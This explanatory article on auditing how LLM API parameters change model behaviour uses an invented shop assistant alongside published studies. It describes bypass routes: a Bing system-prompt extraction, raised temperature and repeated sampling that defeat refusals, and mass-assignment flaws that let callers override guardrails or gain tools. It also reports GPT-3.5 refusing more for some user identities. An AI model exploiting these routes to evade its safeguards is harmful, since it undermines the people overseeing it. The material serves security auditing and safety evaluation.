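# Auditing API parameters for their influence on AI model behaviour

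## How an API request becomes a model's instructions, tools and filters

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program ask another for something over a network. Companies that run large language models sell access to them through APIs. A customer's program sends a request, and the company's server returns the text that the model generates. The request contains the user's words and other named values, such as a language code, a list of tools, a limit on the length of the answer or an identifier for the conversation. Each of these values is a request parameter, or field, whether it is sent in the body of the request, in its headers or in the web address.

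The server can use any of these values to decide what the model reads and what it may do, so two people who type the same sentence may get answers from different models with different instructions. Auditing API parameters means using controlled comparisons to find out which fields change a service's behaviour and by how much. Testers do this on systems that they own or have permission to test. Audits matter to developers because a field that they added to pick a currency may also have swapped the safety instructions. They matter to researchers because a safety evaluation run with one set of values may not describe the service that the public gets with a different set.

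### One request, step by step

The example from here on is an invented retailer of kitchen equipment. It runs a shop assistant, a chat program on its website and in its phone app, for customers in Britain and Canada. Every request contains the customer's message and three other fields: `locale`, a code for language and region (here en-GB or fr-CA); `plan`, which is either basic or plus; and `session_id`, which identifies the conversation. A customer in Leeds types, "The lid of my pressure cooker is stuck. How do I open it?"

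The server first checks the credentials, usually a secret key or a login token. If they are valid, it looks up the account attributes, which are values such as plan or verification status that the server keeps in its own records and does not read from the request. One of them is often an access tier, a level of service or trust that determines which models, tools or safety measures the account gets. The difference between a field and an account attribute matters because anyone who can write a request can put any value in its fields.

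Few requests state every setting, so the server fills in defaults. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a field for the region where the model runs. If a request omits the field, the server uses the default of the customer's workspace, and a region outside the workspace's allowed list produces an error. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes a similar rule for the field that controls processing speed and price. If a request omits that field, the server uses the project's setting. Two accounts can therefore send identical requests and have them handled differently.

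Next the server assembles the prompt. A language model reads one long sequence of text, and the customer's question is usually near the end of it. The system prompt, which tells the model how to behave, comes before the conversation. The application's developer writes some of it, and the API provider may add a provider prompt, which is system-level text of its own that the developer may or may not be able to see. Anthropic's *Define tools* publishes one template. When a request lists tools, the API builds a system prompt that first tells the model it has tools, then gives formatting rules, the tool definitions, the developer's own system prompt and the tool configuration, in that order. The tool list therefore becomes text that the model reads, even though it looks like a list of software functions in the request. An instruction's position and role both matter. In OpenAI's API, for example,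 instructions in the system or developer role take precedence over the user's.

Tools are functions that the model can ask a program to run, such as a search of the shop's catalogue. A separate field usually sets whether the model may, must or must not call one. Anthropic explains that on the Claude models that accept a forced call, the API writes the opening of the model's reply, so the model gives no explanation before the call and skips its usual reasoning step, even if the developer only wanted a reliable tool call.

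The server then picks the model (many services do this earlier, because the prompt depends on it) and the model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it gives every candidate token a score z. The temperature setting T turns scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With two candidate tokens scored 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives them 88% and 12%. Other settings shorten the list of candidates before one is chosen at random. *LLM inference parameters*, a guide from Modular, which makes software for running models, gives an example with eight possible continuations of "I love eating". Keeping the most likely tokens until they cover 90% of the probability retains seven of them, while keeping the top three retains only 53% of the probability.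 These settings don't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training.

Some filters run before the model has written anything. A guardrail is any safety measure around the model, such as a filter, a safety instruction or a classifier, which is a separate model that labels a request or an answer and can trigger a block. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes classifiers that grade prompts and completions separately for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, rating each as safe, low, medium or high. By default, they block anything rated medium or high. For agents, which are systems that act through tools, Microsoft also offers checks on the tool call and the tool's response, and the agent's guardrail completely replaces the underlying model's. Some services also have a fallback, in which another model handles the request after the first model's safeguards decline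 it.

The resolved configuration is the combination of model, prompt, tools, sampling settings and guardrails that the server actually applied to the request, and it can differ from what the client asked for. The response sent back to the customer may report part of it. OpenAI's response gives the processing tier used, with a warning that it may not match the request, and Anthropic's gives the region where the model ran. AWS's *Use placeholder variables in Amazon Bedrock agent prompt templates* describes a console where developers on Amazon's platform can see the agent's prompt with the placeholders filled in. An outside tester generally gets only a few reported values and has to infer the rest from the model's behaviour.

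### Why one address serves everybody

Companies build one endpoint (a single address that receives all requests) with a few rules behind it because this costs far less to run than a separate service for each combination of locale and plan. The retailer would have needed four such services, and would have had to fix every bug in each one. Some companies sell tools for building this kind of endpoint.

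LaunchDarkly, whose software turns features on and off for chosen users, gives an example in its January 2025 guide *Using targeting to manage AI model usage by tier*. In a chat support program, an attribute called `customer_type` is named as a fact about the customer but also determines which model and system message the program uses. Customers whose value is "premium" get one OpenAI model and system message, and everybody else gets another model and message. The application's code is the same in both cases, and a developer can edit the rule without redeploying the program.

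According to LaunchDarkly's *Config targeting*, the service skips any rule that refers to an attribute missing from the customer's data. A rule for customers whose "region is not one of Canada" therefore doesn't apply to a customer with no recorded region, who moves on to later rules and, if none match, gets the default. A tester needs at least three cases: a customer in Canada, one elsewhere, and one with no recorded region. The same software can send a new prompt or model to a percentage of users and raise the share gradually, so two customers with the same relevant attributes may get different configurations this week and the same one next week.

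### The routes by which a field acts

A parameter's value affects the model most directly when it becomes text the model reads. If the shop's template contained the line "The customer's locale is fr-CA", the model might answer in French or quote Canadian prices without any rule in the code telling it to. According to AWS's *Control agent session context*, ordinary session attributes go to the developer's own code. "Prompt session attributes", such as a time zone that lets the agent work out what "tomorrow" means, go there too, but they enter the model's orchestration prompt only if the developer has put a placeholder for them in the template.

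A value can also reach the model indirectly, through a tool's output. In OpenAI's *Reference* for apps inside ChatGPT, a sample café finder takes the user's city from metadata sent with the tool call and returns a list of nearby cafés, which the model reads. The model's answer depends on the city even if the model never receives that metadata field.

When a parameter selects a prompt or a tool list, its value does not reach the model. Code uses the value only to choose among stored options, so all values that choose the same option give the same configuration. If the value were instead passed to the model, each spelling could have a different effect. Selecting a model works the same way but has a much wider effect, because knowledge, style and readiness to refuse may all change together. From outside, this can look like a rewritten system prompt.

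A field that sets a filter may change how much of the model's output gets through without changing what the model writes. Microsoft documents a request header that replaces the usual filter configuration with another of the customer's own for a single call, though customers still need Microsoft's approval to turn filters partly or fully off. Sampling settings change the distribution of answers. A higher temperature may make rare answers, including bad ones, more frequent without changing which answer is most common.

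The remaining route is through session state, which is what the server keeps between calls, such as earlier turns, memory, or a past change of model. Not every API has it. The API in Anthropic's *Create* can work without it if the client resends the earlier turns each time, which lets the tester see the history in the request. OpenAI's API accepts an identifier for a stored conversation and adds that conversation's contents before the new input. In Amazon's agents, requests with the same session identifier belong to one session until an idle limit runs out. Such an identifier affects the model only through what happened under it earlier, and that effect may be gone an hour later.

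Many fields take none of these routes. For instance, OpenAI lets developers attach up to 16 labels to a response for storage and search. A field meant only for logging or billing has no effect on the answer unless code, or the model itself, uses it. This can happen by accident if a programmer saves time by pasting the whole request into the prompt, which includes any billing codes in the model's input.

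Field names can also mislead. In a forum thread, *Why do window.openai.locale and … return different locale values?*, a developer reported that one locale field in a ChatGPT app returned en-US, following the user's settings, while another in the same app returned fr-FR, matching the browser. Another developer reported the same problem. Two forum posts are weak evidence about the product, but they are reason enough to record exactly which field a test has changed.

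### Three configurations for one question

The shop assistant uses all of these routes. Here is what its server resolves for the pressure-cooker question when every request uses the same English wording.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `locale` | en-GB | fr-CA | en-GB |
| `plan` | basic | basic | plus |
| `session_id` | new | new | from an hour ago |
| System prompt | British: explain safe use from the manual | Canadian: refer appliance questions to a service centre | British |
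| Tools | catalogue search | catalogue search | catalogue search, order lookup, refunds |
| Model | small | small | large |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Filter blocks from | medium | low | medium |
| Earlier turns | none | none | six, naming the cooker |

Request 1 will probably return instructions to let the cooker cool and release the pressure before touching the lid. Request 2 may return a telephone number, or a block if the filter classifies a question about a pressurised lid as a mild risk. Request 3 can return advice for that specific cooker, and perhaps an offer of a refund.

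The table omits two details of the invented design. The stricter Canadian filter applies only to the basic plan, so a plus customer in Montreal gets the same threshold as one in Leeds. The server also takes `plan` from the request without checking it against the customer's account, because the developers assumed that the website would fill it in correctly after login.

### What counts as influence

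Let x be the prompt, here the customer's message, let p be the field under test, and let c be all the other settings. Let y be the service's behaviour, which includes the text but also a refusal, a tool call or an error. The field has an influence, for that prompt and those settings, if changing it from a to b changes the distribution of behaviour:

P(y | x, c, p=a) ≠ P(y | x, c, p=b)

The term c covers the other fields, the account attributes, the session history and the server's rules on the day of the test. It excludes the resolved configuration because p may change it. A tester who kept the model and system prompt the same in both arms would remove most of the effect under study.

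The bar in the formula also means that the tester sets p herself and leaves everything else unchanged. Comparing old logs from fr-CA and en-GB customers doesn't meet this condition, since those customers own different products and ask different questions. Request 1 and Request 2 do meet it because only `locale` differs, though the tester could not tell from the result whether `locale` acted through the prompt or the filter. Request 1 and Request 3 differ in both `plan` and `session_id`, so she cannot separate the effects of the two parameters, however many times she repeats the requests.

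The definition refers to distributions because sampling makes single answers a poor guide. Suppose the assistant refers the customer to a service centre in 10% of answers under en-GB and 60% under fr-CA. Despite this large influence, one answer from each would agree on this point 42% of the time (both refer in 6% of pairs, neither in 36%), while two answers under the same en-GB request would disagree 18% of the time. Testers therefore run an A/A test, which compares two identical configurations, to learn how much results differ by chance. Fixing the random seed often makes outputs repeat in a stable set-up, but Modular warns that a change of model version, hardware or batching can still alter them.

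An interaction is an effect that one field has only at certain values of another. In the shop, `plan` changes the filter for fr-CA but not for en-GB, so a tester who tried both plans only with en-GB would wrongly conclude that `plan` doesn't affect filtering. Real APIs have interactions too. The forced tool call described above works on some Claude models but returns an error on Claude Opus 5.5 and several others.

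A parameter that influences a model's behaviour is not necessarily a problem. An influence is intended if the provider meant and documented it, such as temperature changing the variety of answers. It is undocumented if the provider's description gives no reason to expect it. For example, Anthropic describes its region field as controlling where the model runs. If the model also refused requests more often under one region setting than another, that influence would be undocumented, but the cause could be as ordinary as different hardware.

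Clients should not have some kinds of influence at all, even if that influence is carefully documented. ChatGPT passes locale, location and user identifiers to outside tools. *Interface UserContext*, part of mcp-use, a software library for building such tools, describes these values as "client-reported, and unverified", and OpenAI tells developers never to base authorisation on the location or browser hints. If a field lets a caller act for somebody else, the server has to check that the caller is allowed to use it. For example, one operation in Microsoft's interface for agents requires a specific impersonation permission. The shop assistant has no such check on `plan`. The retailer meant the refund tool for plus customers, and may well have documented this, but a basic customer who sends the word "plus" also gets the tool.

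## 2023–2024: Request settings that changed prompts, filters and refusals

By 9 February 2023, a user named Kevin Liu had got Bing Chat, the chat program in Microsoft's search engine, to recite its hidden instructions. Willison (2023), a software developer, posted extracts on his blog that day. According to the extracts, the program was called Sydney internally and had to keep that name secret, write no jokes or poems for influential politicians, and refuse requests to see or change its rules. A model can misquote its own prompt, so the extracts may not be exact, but they gave the public an early look at the hidden text a model receives along with a user's messages.

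Some people wrote unofficial client programs to use Bing Chat outside Microsoft's own page, and these had to send the same kind of request as the page did. The documentation for one client on pkg.go.dev, a public catalogue of software for the Go programming language, lists the request's fields. Besides the user's words, they include lists of options, a tone, a verbosity, a scenario, plugins and the types of message that the server may send back. The message has its own fields for locale, market and region, and a set of location hints for coordinates, country, town, postcode and time offset. The client's built-in plugin has its own option code, which suggests that the option lists turned features on.

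The field names only show what a client could send. Microsoft's server may have ignored some of these values, logged others and checked the rest against the user's account. But the list does show that part of the configuration came from the user's machine, so the server could not safely trust those values as if it had set them itself.

### When a caller sets what the server should set

Web developers had met this problem long before chatbots. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws, calls one form of it mass assignment. Its 2023 list for APIs puts mass assignment in the category API3:2023, broken object property level authorisation. An object is a set of named values, such as a customer's record, and each value is a property. Mass assignment occurs when a caller who is allowed to change some of an object's properties can also change others that they shouldn't be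 able to.

The problem usually starts as a convenience. Web frameworks often copy a request's parameters directly onto an object's properties, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks. Suppose the kitchen retailer's form for changing a delivery address sends a name and an address, and the server copies whatever it receives into the customer's record. That record also contains `plan`, so a customer can upgrade her own account by adding `plan` to the request with the value "plus". Akamai's *What Is BOPLA?* gives the example of an attacker changing a property called `is_admin` to true.

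The shop assistant's existing mistake is milder than mass assignment because its server uses the `plan` value only for the request that contains it. Under mass assignment, the false value enters the stored record, so even a server that reads the plan only from its own records would give the basic customer a refund tool on every later request. A tester can tell the two apart by sending the field once and then omitting it from the next request. If the effect persists, the server has stored the value.

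In an AI service, the object that callers can overwrite may be the configuration. A programmer might start with an object that holds the default system prompt, tools and filter thresholds, then copy the request's fields over it so that customers can choose a language. A caller can then change any property by sending a field with the same name. The fix is to list the fields that each kind of caller may set, and to reject all others or take their values from the account. Bing Chat's field names don't show whether it had this flaw, because Microsoft may have been willing to let any user choose any of the options.

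OWASP merged mass assignment with excessive data exposure because both come from a failure to check authorisation for each property, according to the release notes quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*. In excessive data exposure, a response contains properties that the caller shouldn't see. An attacker who sees `is_admin` in a response learns which name to try in a request. But auditors' work is much easier when responses report the resolved configuration. A provider can meet both needs by reporting the values to callers who are authorised to see them and refusing to accept those values in requests.

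### A safety prompt behind one field

Mistral, a French company that develops language models, gave its customers a setting for changing the model's instructions. According to Mistral's *Safe Prompt*, setting the Boolean field `safe_prompt` to true makes the API put a fixed system prompt of four short sentences before the messages. The prompt begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth" and then instructs the model to give useful but safe answers, avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content, and promote fairness and positivity.

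The field only adds a few lines to the model's input, which the model has some tendency to follow. It doesn't change the model or run a classifier, so a developer who pasted the same sentences into her own system prompt would probably have got much the same result. The wording could also have side effects. A customer who asks the shop assistant about the drawbacks of a pressure cooker is asking for negative content, and a model that took the instruction literally might give her a sales pitch.

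Mistral claimed that, with the prompt on, its models declined every question in a set of adversarial prompts (requests written to draw out forbidden content) supplied by members of its user community. Mistral does not give results with the field set to false, so the claim is weak evidence of the field's influence. The models may have declined most of the questions anyway. Mistral also does not give the number of questions. If there were 60 and they were a fair sample of their kind, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%.

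A safety prompt can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Mistral tested for this with one question, how to kill a Linux process, which sounds violent but is about stopping a program. Both Mistral 7B and Mistral Large answered it with the prompt on, and Mistral 7B added a warning about ending important system processes. A proper test would ask harmful and harmless questions with the field on and off, and repeat each of the four combinations.

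Mistral has since marked `safe_prompt` as deprecated and recommends what it calls custom guardrails.

### Fields that the server ignores

Mistral's *Changelog* (2024) records two changes on 11 January 2024. Mistral corrected its documentation, which had called the `safe_prompt` field `safe_mode`. The API also began rejecting unsupported parameters with the message "Extra inputs are not permitted", where it had previously ignored them silently. These entries suggest that developers who copied the wrong name before that date got a normal answer with no error and no safety prompt, and may have thought the prompt was on.

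If a field appears to have no influence, the server may have read it without any effect on the output, or it may have ignored it. Testers can check whether the server ignores unknown fields by sending one whose name is certainly wrong. If the server returns an error, its acceptance of the real field is evidence that it recognises that field. If it accepts the made-up field too, a null result for any other field shows only that the field had no effect under that spelling.

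Strict checking has spread since then, though unevenly. Anthropic's *Pricing* describes a `speed` field that, when set to "fast", gives quicker output at a higher price on some models. Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error for this setting, while Claude Opus 4.6 accepts the request but runs it at standard speed and the standard rate. A developer who checks only whether the call succeeds, and not its speed or price, would wrongly conclude that fast mode works on Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 lists other values that earlier models accepted and this one rejects, including the one that explicitly turns reasoning off.

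Strictness about names also does nothing about permission, since `plan` is a perfectly valid field in the shop's API.

Even a field that the server recognises and honours can change its meaning over time. In February 2024, Mistral made `mistral-large-latest` an alias for a dated model, `mistral-large-2402`. Such an alias is meant to point to a newer model when one arrives. Mistral's code sample for `safe_prompt` uses the alias, so anyone who ran it with `safe_prompt` off and then on at different times might have been comparing two models. Testers should send the dated name where there is one, and record when there isn't.

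### Filter rules inside the request

Mistral's custom guardrails replaced its safety prompt and act on a different part of the pipeline. According to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, a developer adds a `guardrails` field to the request and sets thresholds between 0 and 1 for categories such as violence, self-harm or tailored medical advice. A classifier scores the incoming messages before the chat model receives them. If a score crosses its threshold, the server returns an error without running the chat model.

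These guardrails check only the input, so a question that looks innocent but leads to a dangerous answer passes through. The old safety prompt remained in the model's context while it generated the answer. However, a classifier's block doesn't depend on the chat model following the safety prompt. A safety evaluation run with `safe_prompt` on therefore can't substitute for one run with guardrails, even though guardrails replaced `safe_prompt`.

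Guardrails are easier to audit than the safety prompt, which gave auditors only the text of the answer. With guardrails, the response includes the classifier's scores whether or not the request passed. In Mistral's example of a blocked request, a message scores 0.3 for sexual content against a threshold of 0.1. Two categories that the sample request doesn't list appear in the same example with a threshold of 1, the value that disables a category. A developer who sets thresholds only for self-harm and sexual content should therefore send a few test messages to check whether Mistral filters the other categories by default.

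Another setting, `block_on_error`, decides what happens if the classifier fails. If it is true, the server blocks the request and returns a different error from the one for forbidden content. If it is false, the request presumably goes ahead unchecked. The setting has no effect while the classifier is working, so a test can detect its influence only by simulating a failure.

Developers can also attach guardrails to an agent. Every conversation with that agent inherits them, but guardrails sent with a single conversation request override the inherited ones. This is convenient for a developer who controls both the agent and the requests. But if her application forwards fields from its users without checking them against a list of permitted fields, it has a mass assignment vulnerability that lets users override the guardrails.

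The big cloud platforms also had settings of this kind. Microsoft's request header, described above, names a stored configuration instead of containing thresholds. By 2024 other platforms used both designs. Google's Gemini API accepted a list of harm categories with a blocking threshold for each, and a request to Amazon Bedrock could name a stored guardrail and its version. If the thresholds are in the request, a saved copy is a record of what the developer asked for. If the request contains only a name, the same request can behave differently after somebody edits the stored configuration, and nobody can tell why from the log unless it includes the version.

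Saved thresholds aren't a complete record either, because the classifier can change. Mistral says it plans to keep improving it, and that policies that rely on its scores may need recalibrating. With the threshold set at 0.1, a message that passes in spring can be blocked in autumn. Anthropic also later added a `fallbacks` field for a second model, so a block doesn't always end a request.

### The instructions that come with tools

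Listing tools in a request also adds instructions to the prompt, though this is less obvious from the name than the purpose of the filter fields or `safe_prompt`. As described above, Anthropic's API builds a system prompt around the developer's own whenever a request lists tools. Anthropic charges for that text, so it publishes the length in tokens. The published lengths show that the text has varied with the model, the date and `tool_choice`, the field that controls whether the model may call a tool.

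In October 2025 Anthropic listed 346 tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 if `tool_choice` was "auto" (the model decides) or "none" (no calls), and 313 if it was "any" (the model must call some tool) or named a particular tool. The table below adds the current figures and those from Anthropic's *Tool use pricing and tokens* from 2024, when the company gave one number per model.

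| Model | 2024 | October 2025: auto or none | October 2025: any or named tool | October 2026: auto or none | October 2026: any or named tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 395 | 530 | 281 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | – | 264 | 340 | 264 | 355 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 346 | 313 | 313 | 315 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | – | 496 | 588 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 	– | – | 286 | rejected |

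Anthropic's table entry for Opus 4.1 changed between 2025 and the following year, although the model's name did not. In 2025, a request that forced a tool call came with 33 fewer tokens of instructions than one that let the model choose. A year later, it came with two more. Either Anthropic rewrote the prompt around an unchanged model or it corrected its table. The published figures don't show which, but a tester could find out from her own measurements from both years.

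The value "none" stops the model from calling tools, but it isn't equivalent to sending no tools. If the request still lists one tool, the API adds the full instructions, 286 tokens on Opus 5.5, and the tool's definition. If the request lists no tools, "none" adds nothing. An experiment on the effect of tool access needs both conditions, because the first removes only the ability to call tools, while the second also removes the added text from the prompt.

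Token counts allow a tester to detect such text without ever seeing it. Let N₀ be the number of input tokens that the API reports for a message with no tools. Let S be the length of the hidden instructions and D the length of one tool definition. With one tool the count should be

N₁ = N₀ + S + D

and with two tools of equal length

N₂ = N₀ + S + 2D

so that

S = 2N₁ − N₂ − N₀

Suppose the three counts are 20, 393 and 453. Then S is 786 − 453 − 20, or 313 tokens. The result may be off by a few tokens, because separators and different tool names use tokens too. Anthropic also has an endpoint that estimates a request's token count, so the tester can do the whole measurement without generating an answer, and random sampling can't affect it. If the service stores parts of a prompt for reuse, it may report those tokens separately, and the tester has to add them back.

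The reported token count shows the length of the text a provider adds only if the provider includes that text in the count. It doesn't show the content, and two prompts of 313 tokens could contain opposite instructions. The count is most useful when the provider publishes neither the text nor its length, which became an issue with the prompt that OpenAI adds for GPT-5.

Ready-made toolsets add far more input tokens, about 4,500 for Anthropic's current computer-use set and about 6,600 for its browser set, according to Anthropic. The extra text is a reason to suspect an influence on the model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove one. Anthropic also says its testing suggests that forcing tool calls doesn't reduce performance, but this refers to how well the model does its task and doesn't cover refusals.

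In at least one case, a tool's wording alone can cause a refusal. Anthropic warns developers against defining a tool parameter that asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the request may end in a `reasoning_extraction` refusal. This could happen even when the user asks a harmless question, such as one about the weather, so a tester who looked only at the conversation would not find the cause.

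### Temperature and refusals

Sampling settings can change how often a model refuses, even though they add no text and call no filter. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) credits Yangsibo Huang and colleagues with an early demonstration. In work first released in 2023, Huang's group found that varying only settings such as temperature substantially raised the rate at which safety-trained open-source models complied with harmful requests.

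The softmax formula given earlier explains how this can happen. A model responding to a harmful request might have two candidate openings, "Sorry" with a score of 5 and "Sure" with a score of 1. It would pick "Sure" 0.03% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 1.8% at 1, and 12% at 2. After opening with "Sure", the model tends to comply with the request. With greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, this model would refuse every time.

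A small chance per answer grows quickly if a user can ask again. Five independent attempts at the imaginary model would produce at least one "Sure" 9% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 47% at a temperature of 2. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for repeated attempts by giving each prompt to a model K times, with K usually 5. Safe@1 is the share of those answers that are safe. Safe@K is 1 if all K answers are safe and 0 otherwise, averaged over the prompts.

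Jiang and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. As the temperature rose to 1.2, the Safe@K of R1-7B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fell from 30% to less than 20%. Top-p, the cut-off by total probability, and top-k, the cut-off by number of tokens, had no significant effect. For repeated sampling, they used only 60 prompts from one collection of harmful requests and 50 from another. If the temperature results come from the same sets, a fall of ten points amounts to five or six prompts.

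In their main results, R1-7B gave safe answers 35% of the time on the set of 60. If every prompt had the same 35% chance of a safe answer, all five answers would have been safe for about 0.5% of prompts, but they were all safe for 15%. So the prompts must differ a great deal, with the model nearly always answering some safely and nearly always failing on others. Temperature can most affect the prompts in between, and averaging over a whole benchmark dilutes that effect.

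(It is tempting to read the effect of temperature off the same results by comparing the greedy column with the sampled one, where DeepSeek's full-size R1 goes from 85% safe to 94%. But the greedy runs used 310 prompts and the sampled runs used 60 of them, so two things changed at once.)

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a somewhat different result in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They trained two DeepSeek models with PreSafe, a method that teaches a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts to reason, then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse. Temperature again had the strongest effect. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8. Raising top-p or top-k also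 increased the rate, but less strongly and most visibly at very high values.

Neither group tested why they disagree about top-p, but the arithmetic suggests an answer. In the imaginary model at a temperature of 1, "Sorry" has 98% of the probability. A top-p of 0.95 keeps only "Sorry" and makes compliance impossible, while a top-p of 0.99 also keeps "Sure". So top-p can matter for a model that nearly always refuses, as the PreSafe models do. R1-7B had no such extra training. If a model is about as likely to comply as to refuse, any ordinary top-p keeps both openings, and changing it has little effect. By the same reasoning, the effect of top-p should depend on temperature. At a temperature of 2, "Sorry" has only 88%, so a top-p of 0.95 also keeps "Sure". This assumes that the server applies temperature before top-p, and it oversimplifies reasoning models, which make many choices in their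 chain of thought before they refuse.

The measurements differed too. Jiang and colleagues checked whether an answer was unsafe, using the Llama Guard classifier, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Chen and colleagues checked whether the model had failed to refuse, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge for this experiment. When they compared four judges, 23% of the answers that GPT-4o-mini counted as successful attacks were not successes by majority vote. At a high temperature, a model may also produce rambling text that neither refuses nor helps, which a refusal judge and a harm judge can score differently.

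Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect from turning off the chain of thought. The attack success rate of the untreated 7B model on WildJailbreak fell from 80% to 25%, but its score on a mathematics competition also fell, from 50% to 19%. The effect of the chain's length seems less simple. Shortening it from 1,024 tokens lowered the attack success rate in their tests, but Jiang and colleagues found that forcing a much longer one also made models safer than the default. Fields that turn reasoning on or off therefore deserve at least as much attention in an audit as temperature. This includes fields that do so indirectly, such as a forced tool call on Claude, which skips the reasoning step.

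Howard and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on temperature. They gave 2,650 prompts to seven open models and noted which ones each model refused under greedy decoding. Then they sampled each prompt ten times at temperatures up to 2 and used three judge models to check whether the refusals persisted. At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of refusals persisted. But between 14.5% and 38% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got a coherent answer instead of a refusal in at least one of the ten attempts.

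Their remedy, refusal-gated decoding, begins the answer greedily and compares the first tokens with a list of known refusal openings. If they match, the model finishes the refusal greedily. Otherwise, the program discards those tokens and samples a fresh answer at the high temperature. This raised the average to 98.3% and added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for prompts that the model answered. The first tokens are enough to detect a refusal because refusals are so uniform. Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 refusals on one set of harmful prompts with "I'm sorry, but I".

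The method preserves refusals the model would give under greedy decoding, including mistaken refusals of harmless requests, and adds no protection where the greedy answer is already harmful. If an auditor raised the temperature on a service that used it, ordinary answers would become more varied, but most refusals would stay word for word the same. An auditor who tested only refusals would therefore find that temperature had almost no influence.

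Safety tests often use greedy decoding because it makes results easy to repeat. The shop assistant never uses greedy decoding, so a greedy test would measure its behaviour under a setting that customers never encounter.

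## 2024–2026: How identity and location fields change answers

A model scores each candidate word using all the text before it, and temperature affects only how the model then chooses among the candidates. A name, country or occupation that a server writes into the prompt can therefore shift an answer even if no rule refers to it. For example, the model uses the line "Location: Kiribati" in scoring every word that follows, even in a poem unrelated to Kiribati.

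A small change in a word's score can change the answer. At a temperature of 1, adding 3 to the score multiplies the word's odds by about 20. Models probably learn during training to adjust their answers to a stated location, since people who mention where they live usually do so because it matters to their question. A date that the provider inserts can influence answers in the same way.

### Refusals by age, ethnicity and football team

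Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested whether facts about the user changed how often GPT-3.5 refused requests. GPT-3.5 was the free ChatGPT model at the time, and newer models may behave differently. Each conversation began with a short user biography, such as one for a Minnesota Vikings fan called Sarah, followed by a sensitive request, such as asking how people cheat on tests. They used 45 requests for restricted information and 30 on each side of American politics, and collected more than 225,000 responses.

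Users' stated politics had the largest effect. GPT-3.5 refused 76% of right-leaning requests from liberal users but 44% from conservative users. It refused 68% of left-leaning requests from conservatives and 40% from liberals. Younger, female and Asian-American users got more refusals when they asked for restricted information.

Li and colleagues also tested biographies of fans of every National Football League team. They listed each biography's refusal rate on every request, then correlated that list separately with the average list for declared conservatives and the one for declared liberals. They call the difference between the two correlations guardrail conservatism. It was higher for teams whose real fans lean Republican, with a moderate correlation of 0.42 across teams, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Politics can't explain all the differences between teams. Los Angeles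 Chargers fans had the highest refusal rate for all three kinds of request, and compared with Philadelphia Eagles fans they got 10 points more refusals on left-leaning requests and 7 more on right-leaning ones.

These experiments changed much more than one field. ChatGPT wrote five biographies per group, each five sentences long, with different names, jobs and family histories. Only the women's biographies mentioned gender explicitly. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, refusals differed significantly for restricted information but not for political requests. The political results are therefore firmer than the restricted-information results for age, gender and ethnicity, which may partly reflect the particular people ChatGPT invented.

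The percentages also cover only borderline requests. Li and colleagues kept a request only if GPT-3.5 refused it for some but not all of 22 trial biographies. This makes differences easier to find, but a 32-point gap on these requests would be much smaller across everything people ask.

When given any user biography, GPT-3.5 used fewer stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and more often changed the subject gently, but the total number of refusals was no lower. A tester who counted only stock phrases would have wrongly concluded that a biography makes the model more willing to help.

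A name alone can suggest a person's gender or ethnicity. OpenAI's researchers studied this case in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). "First-person" fairness means fairness towards the user, as opposed to somebody the user asks about. Names matter in practice because a chatbot with a memory may put the user's name into the prompt of later conversations.

### A country in the prompt

A country is easier to vary than a life story, and many services already send one. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) tested 193 countries on five models with requests unrelated to place, such as "Write a metaphor involving time." They call it location leakage when the answer mentions the user's country anyway. For example, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, generated a metaphor describing time as a tide in Kiribati for a user there.

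The country appeared in a profile block at the start of the user's message, in a system prompt describing the model as a helpful assistant for a user in that country, or in both. The profile block had a location line between start and end markers. With 100 requests from the Infinite Chats collection and 193 countries, each condition should contain 19,300 answers. Without any location, no model leaked in more than 0.04% of answers.

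| Model | System prompt | Profile block | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 21.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 14.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 9.3% | 10.3% |

The same fact affected Claude four times as much in the user's message as in the system prompt, so a developer who moves the location line from one to the other, even just to tidy the code, also changes the answers. The two placements interact. If they acted independently on Claude, using both would produce leaks in about 19% of answers, but the actual figure was 11.1%, lower than with the user-message block alone. For Llama, independent effects would give 39%, and the test found 31.7%. GPT-5-nano's result for the combination is weaker evidence because it comes from only 5,363 answers.

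Col and Chan didn't test why the placements combine in this way, but the wording of the system prompt may be part of the reason. The version in the main text includes instructions to be concise and "avoid being generic". Concise answers have less room to mention a country, but avoiding generic answers encourages concrete detail, and the country is the only detail the model has about the user. The appendix contains two other wordings, so it isn't certain which one produced which rate.

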